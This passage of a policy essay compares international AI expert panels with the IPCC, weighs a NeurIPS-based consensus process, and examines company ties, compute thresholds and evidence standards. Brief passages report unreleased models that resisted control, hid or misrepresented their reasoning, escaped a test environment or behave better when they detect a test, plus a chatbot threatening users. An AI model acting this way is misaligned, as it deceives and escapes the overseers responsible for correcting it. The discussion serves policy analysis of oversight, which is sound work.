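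| How often it reports | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs | Every six to seven years, with special reports |

The AI panels copied the IPCC's basic job, which is to review existing research for governments without recommending policies, and its concern with including many countries. They rejected its six-year cycle, which would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three to eight times from one annual report to the next.

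They also rejected the IPCC's practice of having governments approve summaries line by line. Under that procedure, a government could hold up a sentence about its own companies until the scientists weakened it. Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's worst independence problem, and Bengio said people who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries advised his panel to keep science and policy apart. The UN panel's findings need no approval from the UN or any government.

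The IPCC benefits from government approval of its summaries, because a government whose delegates have accepted every sentence can't easily call the summary biased the next day. The United States voted against the appointment of the UN's AI panel and had no part in its text, so it can ignore the findings without consequence. Governments still have some power over the panel even though they don't approve its text, because the General Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference at a review that begins in 2027. The National Academies' experience in 2026 shows that threatening a whole institution can work even when the rules prevent interference with a single report.

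The AI panels also have no equivalent of the IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty. In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The rules for the International AI Safety Report require no such scale, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt one. Without such a scale, members with very different estimates can all accept the warning about "catastrophic outcomes".

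The IPCC's likelihood terms would help with many claims about AI, such as the claim that agents will be able to do a month's work by a given date, but they would help less with catastrophe. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers 0 to 33 percent, and a 5 percent chance of human extinction would count as "very unlikely". That sounds reassuring, although most people would find such a chance terrifying. For a risk this severe, a panel would do better to publish its members' probability estimates.

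### Agreement and extreme outcomes

Some climate scientists think that the search for agreement makes IPCC reports too mild. Their best-known example is the 2007 report's projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The scientists who wrote it couldn't agree on how much faster the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, so they left any future acceleration out of the range. They said so in the report, but a coastal planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have underestimated the risk. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that policymakers also need to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus can exclude.

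The IPCC later found a way to warn of an extreme outcome without requiring agreement on its exact probability. Its 2021 report gave a main range for sea level and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 was improbable but couldn't be ruled out if emissions stayed very high.

Ressa's account of the UN panel at the launch sounds a lot like the process Oppenheimer complained about. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "You build toward the center", and she called the result the floor of the panel's concern. If 39 members put the chance of some disaster at 10 percent or more and the last one puts it at 1 percent, the strongest warning all 40 can sign is that the chance is at least 1 percent. Readers can't tell from that warning that 39 members think the chance is at least ten times higher. The panel doesn't require full unanimity, which should limit this effect, but Ressa's description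 suggests that some of it remained.

Tucker and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism. They think the preliminary report gives too much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harm existing systems already do, and they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Both criticisms could be right. A panel can pick alarming subjects because its leading members care about them, and then describe them in mild terms because everybody has to accept the wording.

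The September brief handled this better. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This resembles the IPCC's 2021 solution, since members with very different estimates can accept both statements and readers still learn about the worst case.

### Whether the panels speak for AI researchers

The argument that these panels speak for AI researchers rests mainly on who took part. No survey of AI researchers has had the help of Hinton, Narayanan and Dietterich together, and few people who answer a 15-minute questionnaire have spent months reading the research on loss of control. The International AI Safety Report also went to reviewers at the companies that build the leading models, whose employees the academic surveys mostly miss. To learn what the evidence shows, a government could reasonably trust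 these documents more than an average of several thousand quick survey replies. The UN panel also held an open call for members, which the National Academy of Sciences does not do.

But AI researchers as a group had no say in who served on either panel. A government picked Bengio to run the first, and he picked the writers. The General Assembly appointed the second from a list that the Secretary-General drew up, and about 1.5 percent of applicants got a seat. Researchers without a seat have no vote on who represents them and no regular way to comment on drafts. Of Bommasani's two tests for consensus formation, the panels do fairly well on credibility, because they rely on evidence and no government can dictate the text, but poorly on legitimacy, because scientists can't easily take part.

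The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advise the first and belong to the second, so a conclusion that appears in both reports doesn't count as two independent judgements. Bengio has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a lawmaker who distrusts him for that has a reason to distrust both reports. At the launch he told reporters that he was agnostic about predictions from people at AI companies that AI could be improving itself within two years, but said that his role was to warn that this could happen and that "we're not ready".

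On balance, the panels inform governments but don't speak for AI researchers. Neither panel claims to speak for them, and the disclaimer in the International AI Safety Report is close to a denial that it does. A senator who quoted the September brief could fairly say that an international panel of experts had examined a real incident and found no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. She would need the surveys to say how many AI researchers agree.

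## Designs for a machine learning body, and the problem of company ties

Most AI researchers have no way to take part in either international panel. At NeurIPS 2025, Bommasani proposed that the conference bring researchers together to look for agreement on policy. An open process like that could include far more of the field than an academy does, but it would also include many people who work for the companies that governments want to regulate.

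### The case for NeurIPS

Bommasani argues that NeurIPS does better than any other institution on both of his tests, legitimacy and credibility. A legitimate process has to be easy for scientists to join, and more than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data about the field, puts attendance in 2025 at about 26,400, including people online. That is more than twice the attendance of the next largest AI conference. Researchers who can't get a visa could take part through OpenReview, the website NeurIPS already uses for peer review.

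Bommasani's argument for credibility relies mostly on reputation. NeurIPS ranks seventh among all scientific venues on one measure of citations, and he thinks a process that convinces AI scientists will probably convince policymakers too. This seems optimistic, because the Academies' 2025 report on greenhouse gases agreed with most of climate science and the EPA still rescinded its finding that the gases endanger public health.

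Bommasani rejects the alternatives. The International AI Safety Report already takes more than a hundred people many months, so he would rather its writers pass on agreements that scientists reach elsewhere. He thinks the AI summits are too political. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris told one that the world should address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told another that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Other AI conferences draw on fewer parts of the field. Bommasani also worries about having several efforts at once, since two bodies that announced different agreements would leave a legislator no better informed.

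He suggests that NeurIPS start with three cheap trials:

- A standing working group of leading researchers and AI policy specialists would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at a special session in December.
- A special paper track would run for one year. It would publish surveys of scientists' views, analyses of studies that conflict, and "if-then" plans like the one the Academies' life sciences committee recommended.
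- The main programme would include a debate on a disputed question, and NeurIPS would survey researchers before and after the conference.

The surveys look like the best of these, because they would be useful even if nobody changed their mind. The hour-long debate is riskier, because opinion could shift toward the side with the better speaker rather than the better argument.

Bommasani doesn't explain who would choose the working group's members. If the conference's leaders picked them, ordinary researchers would have about as much say as they have over an Academies committee. The group would then do badly on his own test of easy participation, even if thousands of people came to hear its conclusions. He also admires the IPCC's authors for reaching agreement by argument rather than by voting. A working group that did the same would need a published way to record dissent, which the UN panel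 lacked when it started.

### Two objections

Bommasani expects many researchers to say that policy isn't NeurIPS's job. He replies that the conference already helps scientists form a consensus whenever its reviewers decide which results are credible, and that it accepts papers on AI policy. Its scope has also grown a lot since the first conference in 1987, when a paper like the 2024 award winner on collecting human feedback from many cultures would have been unthinkable. He would keep to technical questions and leave out whether regulating AI is a good idea.

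This reply is fair as far as subject matter goes. But NeurIPS can accept two papers that contradict each other without taking a side, and a consensus statement in its own name would commit it to one. The Academies became less free to ignore politicians after their reports annoyed enough of them, and the same could happen to a conference that depends on visas and government research grants.

The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, and others expect an important but fairly ordinary technology. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC's long effort to reach agreement. He thinks people with very different forecasts can still agree that the field needs better measurements, or agree on what they don't know and how to find out. For example, researchers who disagree about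 how dangerous it is to release a model openly mostly agree on judging the danger by how much the model adds to what people could already do.

He is probably right that such agreements are possible. They would help a legislator decide which tests a law should require. But they wouldn't help her much with the question that worried Congress in September 2026, because she would still need to know how many researchers expect a catastrophe.

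### What the organisations have done

NeurIPS has taken a small step in this direction. Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, announced a track for papers that argue for a position, including on the use of AI in public policy. Another large conference, ICML, had started one the year before. NeurIPS (2026) kept the track for a second year and asked for more evidence and a wider range of technical topics. The plans didn't include a working group, a survey of researchers' views on policy or any other procedure for reaching agreement. A position paper is nearly the opposite of a consensus statement, since its authors argue for their own view.

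The track's first two years also show how hard it is to run an open process with volunteers. About 35 percent of the reviewers in 2025 were unresponsive, so the organisers had to find emergency replacements and send out decisions late. In 2026 they required authors to write their papers substantially by themselves and use AI only for copy-editing, because they saw AI-written papers as an acute risk to peer review (NeurIPS, 2026). A call for comments on AI policy would attract even more machine-written text, some of it from people with a commercial interest in the result.

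Bommasani thought it was too early to judge the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in February 2025. IASEAI has since grown to more than 2,000 members and set up a Council to develop its policies, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation whose director sits on that Council. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second conference.

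IASEAI therefore already has members, committees and a body that adopts policies, while NeurIPS has none of these for speaking on behalf of AI researchers. But IASEAI also campaigns for enforceable rules on AI companies. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) describes the ten-point call to action that ended its first conference. People who oppose such rules have little reason to join, so a vote of IASEAI's members would be poor evidence of what AI researchers think, though good evidence of what supporters of AI regulation want it to contain.

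The engineering society IEEE makes a stronger claim. According to IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees*, its American AI policy committee lobbies Congress with positions that the society's board has adopted and that "reflect a consensus viewpoint" of its US members. The committee is full. Most IEEE members don't work on AI, so even an accurate account of their views wouldn't show what AI researchers think.

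Smaller groups can agree much faster. Scientists from several countries produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) through a series of invitation-only meetings. The statement asks governments to prepare for AI emergencies and arrange independent audits. Its signatories agree with each other, but the organisers chose whom to invite, so the statement, like any list of signatures, doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks.

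### Company jobs and company money

All these groups, except perhaps the smallest, have to decide what to do about company employees. The National Academies can usually find enough experts without ties to the industry they are studying, although they couldn't for every discipline on their crops committee. This is harder in machine learning, but how much harder depends on which researchers the body needs.

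Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and universities made one on their own, according to Stanford HAI. Most of the rest were collaborations between the two. Nearly everyone with direct experience of training and testing the strongest models works for a company.

By contrast, universities accounted for 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies for only 11.5 percent, though the companies' share was about a quarter in the United States. Companies also produced fewer of the 100 most cited papers, falling from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. A body that needed experts on the theory of learning, or on how AI affects schools, could find plenty of them at universities.

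Most new AI PhDs still go to companies. *AI in Academia* (Boston, 2026) puts the share at almost 63 percent in 2024, down from a peak of 77 percent in 2022. Stanford HAI calls the share flat, but also reports that all the growth in new PhDs in the United States and Canada went to academia.

University researchers may also receive company funding. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from less than 2 percent before 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name their funders and NeurIPS wasn't among the ten conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding, more worrying for a policy body, that 59 percent of papers in top AI journals about the field's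 ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

The widest definition of a tie covers most of the field. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites researchers who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. It also quotes their comparison of NeurIPS to an imagined leading health policy conference funded largely by tobacco companies.

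The comparison is a bit unfair to NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2025) listed Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Google and Microsoft among its top tier of exhibitors, along with at least seven trading firms, such as Citadel and Jane Street, which mostly come to hire people and have much less at stake in AI safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in either of the top two tiers. The list doesn't give amounts, so it doesn't show how much of its income the conference would risk by endorsing a rule the AI companies disliked. A conference that wanted to speak on policy ought to publish that figure.

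Bommasani acknowledges that industry's role in the conference, including in its leadership, could be a source of pressure. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But conflicts in peer review are mostly personal, such as when a reviewer used to supervise the author, and NeurIPS can solve them by sending the paper to somebody else. If the question is whether to regulate AI companies, a large part of the conference has a conflict, and there may not be enough people without one who have the right knowledge.

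### Models that outsiders can't test

Company employees also have evidence that other researchers lack. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some of these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden or misrepresented their reasoning.

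An independent committee that tested only public models could therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased version of Claude, and unreleased models broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July. Companies have also become more secretive about the models they release. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

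Employees who know more can't easily share it because they normally owe their company confidentiality, and Mills doesn't name the ones she spoke to. Her article shows that a good number of well-placed people are alarmed, but a reader can't check the test results they described or tell what share of their colleagues agree. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

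Some company employees probably play down the risks because they own shares and want to keep their jobs. But Mills's sources, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's former colleagues were all more alarmed than their employers' business interests would suggest. Employees can also exaggerate what their models can do, or come to share the beliefs of a company whose founders worried about catastrophe from the start. A body that excluded employees would remove a real source of bias without knowing whether that bias understated or overstated the risks.

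### Whether insiders should write the report

The simplest remedy is to bar people with company ties from writing the report. This works if the rule covers only current employees and people with large shareholdings, and the International AI Safety Report had no authors who listed a leading developer as their employer. If the rule covered everyone who had ever taken company money, it would exclude most computer science professors. The people left might be very independent, but few of them would have ever trained a large model.

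Disclosing company ties lets a body keep the experts who have them, and lets readers decide how far to trust that expertise. But disclosure can be incomplete. In 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors published an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors then added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but didn't name them. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group published a new version that named many of these ties.

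The list is much better than the note because a reader can check whether a recommendation would help a particular author's company. But she still can't tell whether the author's tie to that company influenced the text, so disclosure alone isn't enough if eight of twelve authors have ties to developers.

A body can also hear insiders as witnesses and have other people write the report. Parliamentary committees and courts work this way, and Academies committees can too. An engineer from OpenAI could explain how the company's monitors work and where they fail, then leave the room before the authors decided whether the monitoring was good enough. This seems clearly better than making her an author or ignoring her. But the company would normally choose which engineer to send and what she could talk about. An employee who came without permission would need legal protection, and whistleblower protection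 is among the measures Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt.

Witnesses can still be wrong, so the authors need a way to check what they hear. The best way is to give independent testers access to the models, including unreleased ones. Some companies allow this voluntarily, but if a company can withdraw access after a harsh report, the testers have a reason to soften their findings. A private body such as NeurIPS couldn't force a company to grant access, so guaranteed access would need a law. That law would also have to protect trade secrets and keep a dangerous model from leaking to more people.

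A government testing institute could hold the legal right of access and run the tests that the expert body asked for. The body could then publish how long the testers had, what they could see and who paid them, because an afternoon with a restricted version of a model proves very little. Even full access has limits, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use.

Each remedy deals with a different part of the problem. Excluding employees makes the authors more independent but leaves them with less evidence, and access gives outsiders evidence without making anyone impartial. A body could sensibly combine all four by barring current company employees as authors, publishing every other tie, calling employees as witnesses and checking their main claims on the models. That would be slower and more expensive than any one remedy, so it makes most sense for questions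 about what the strongest models can do.

### One question for an academy, a conference and a panel

Suppose a Senate committee asks in December 2026 whether training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations should trigger regulation. The number comes from Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days of training.

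The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training starts whether it will cross it. Outsiders can often estimate the figure too, even for companies that don't disclose it. The main drawback is that capable models don't always need that much computing. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It matched Grok 4 on several tests, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Even with 50 trillion tokens, a model of Olmo's size would need only

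6 × (32 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations,

or a tenth of the threshold. Similar scores on a few tests don't make two models equally dangerous, but a regulator who looked only at computing could miss some capable models.

Bommasani finds three camps among researchers. Some think compute thresholds work if governments design them well, some think they are too poor a guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside a more direct measure of risk, such as test results. Casper and colleagues add that whether a threshold is suitable should depend on what it triggers. They distinguish *process regulation*, which governs how developers work and what they have to report, from *substantive regulation*, which limits what they can do with their systems. A badly chosen threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork if it only makes developers register a model, but it could block something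 useful and harmless if it stops them from deploying the model.

So the Senate's question is really at least two questions, and a good process would have to notice that.

**An elected academy.** The first design is an academy modeled on the NAS, with the same rules for its studies. If the statement of task mentioned only training compute, reviewers could object to a chapter on better alternatives, such as a threshold based on a company's total spending. At the pace of the Academies' life sciences study, the committee would report in April 2028.

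The report would probably distinguish carefully between registration and restrictions. But the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. Even if growth slowed, a threshold that applied to a few leading developers when the study began might apply to many more when it ended. The committee would also be tempted to agree that compute is "an imperfect but useful proxy", a statement that people in at least two of the three camps could sign.

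NeurIPS could run an open process, starting in January 2027 with a working group and a public call for evidence. It could publish the best papers on thresholds, hold a debate in December, and survey the same people before and after the debate. If it surveyed different people each time, a change in the result might only reflect a change in who attended.

The process would be open to students and to researchers from countries that have never had a member in the NAS, and one of them might well suggest a better threshold than those in the Senate's question. Bommasani expects open discussion to produce hybrid options, such as a rule that applies only to models that use a lot of computing and also score high on a test of dangerous capabilities.

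But an open vote is easier for a company to capture than an academy, where it would need decades to get enough of its people elected. Suppose 2,500 people answer the survey and half support the threshold. If one company persuades 250 more of its employees to answer and oppose the threshold, support drops to about 45 percent. NeurIPS could limit the damage by reporting company employees' answers separately from everyone else's.

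**A standing panel.** The Senate could instead put its question to a panel of 50 researchers who vote by name, like the Clark Center's economists. The organisers would split the question into short statements, and the results might look like this:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute is a good guide to how dangerous a model is. | 14 | 26 | 10 |
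| Developers should have to register models trained with more than 10^26 operations. | 37 | 6 | 7 |
| Developers should need a government licence to train such models. | 15 | 23 | 12 |

These votes are invented, but they show what a committee's single text could leave out. A legislator who heard only that most experts think compute is a poor guide to danger might drop the threshold altogether, even though most of those experts want to use it for registration. She could have the table in a few weeks and see how the members with company ties voted.

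The panel wouldn't be much help in writing the law, since members' comments are short and nobody checks their evidence. Organisers could reduce their own influence over the result by drawing members at random from researchers who have recently published papers and paying them enough to stay, though some of these members would know little about regulation.

| | Elected academy | Open conference process | Standing panel |
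| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 15 months or more | About a year | Weeks |
| Inclusion | About a dozen authors | Thousands, in person or online | A few dozen voters |
| Independence | Strict rules for authors, but a sponsor helps set the question | Company staff take part and companies help pay for the event | Ties are visible beside each vote, but the organisers pick the voters |
| Usefulness | Detailed reasons that an agency can cite | New options and a record of whether opinion moved | An exact count with short explanations |

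For this question, the panel looks like the best place to start, because registration is a small burden and Congress could change the number later. A licensing requirement would deserve the slower study, since a mistake would do much more harm. None of the three could settle how much burden on developers is fair, though the panel would at least make clear that its members were voting on it.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

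All of this assumes that legislators should find out what experts think before acting. Casper and colleagues object that demanding strong evidence first can delay rules a country needs. They give three main reasons.

One problem is that companies control much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. If regulators need proof of a problem before they can require reports, and outsiders need the reports to prove the problem, a company can delay regulation just by not publishing them.

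They also point out that some disasters come with little warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect engineers' concerns. A model's good behavior so far is some evidence that it is safe, but weaker evidence than it seems if the danger appears only when models become more capable.

Their last reason is that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years asking for more research before governments acted. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to be suspicious when an AI company asks for more research, but it doesn't show that waiting is usually a mistake, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A list of feared technologies that proved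 harmless would suggest that waiting is usually right.

They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because registration and reporting produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and registration of powerful models whether or not the developer plans to release them. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

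Bommasani and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". By July 2025, he and a larger group were making a case much closer to Casper's. They acknowledged that industries had used uncertainty to avoid regulation, and argued that governments should use policy to get better evidence instead of waiting for it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

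The two groups now agree on most of what governments should do first. They still seem to differ on costly restrictions, mainly over how much evidence is enough to justify them. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, a reporting rule that costs $20 million a year is worth having if it has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of preventing one. A licensing rule that costs $20 billion a year needs a 1 in 100 chance. A legislator could reasonably support the reporting rule based on a plausible argument but want far better evidence for licensing. If the catastrophe could kill everyone, though, $2 trillion is much too low, and she might accept weaker evidence for licensing as well.

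Bommasani's group also recommends if-then plans. Researchers who disagree about whether models will learn to escape their developers' control might still agree that a developer should stop training a model that has escaped twice. A machine learning body could ask its members to vote on rules like that before anyone knows which company they would affect. But someone outside the company would have to find out about the escapes, and a developer with no duty to report incidents could keep them secret.
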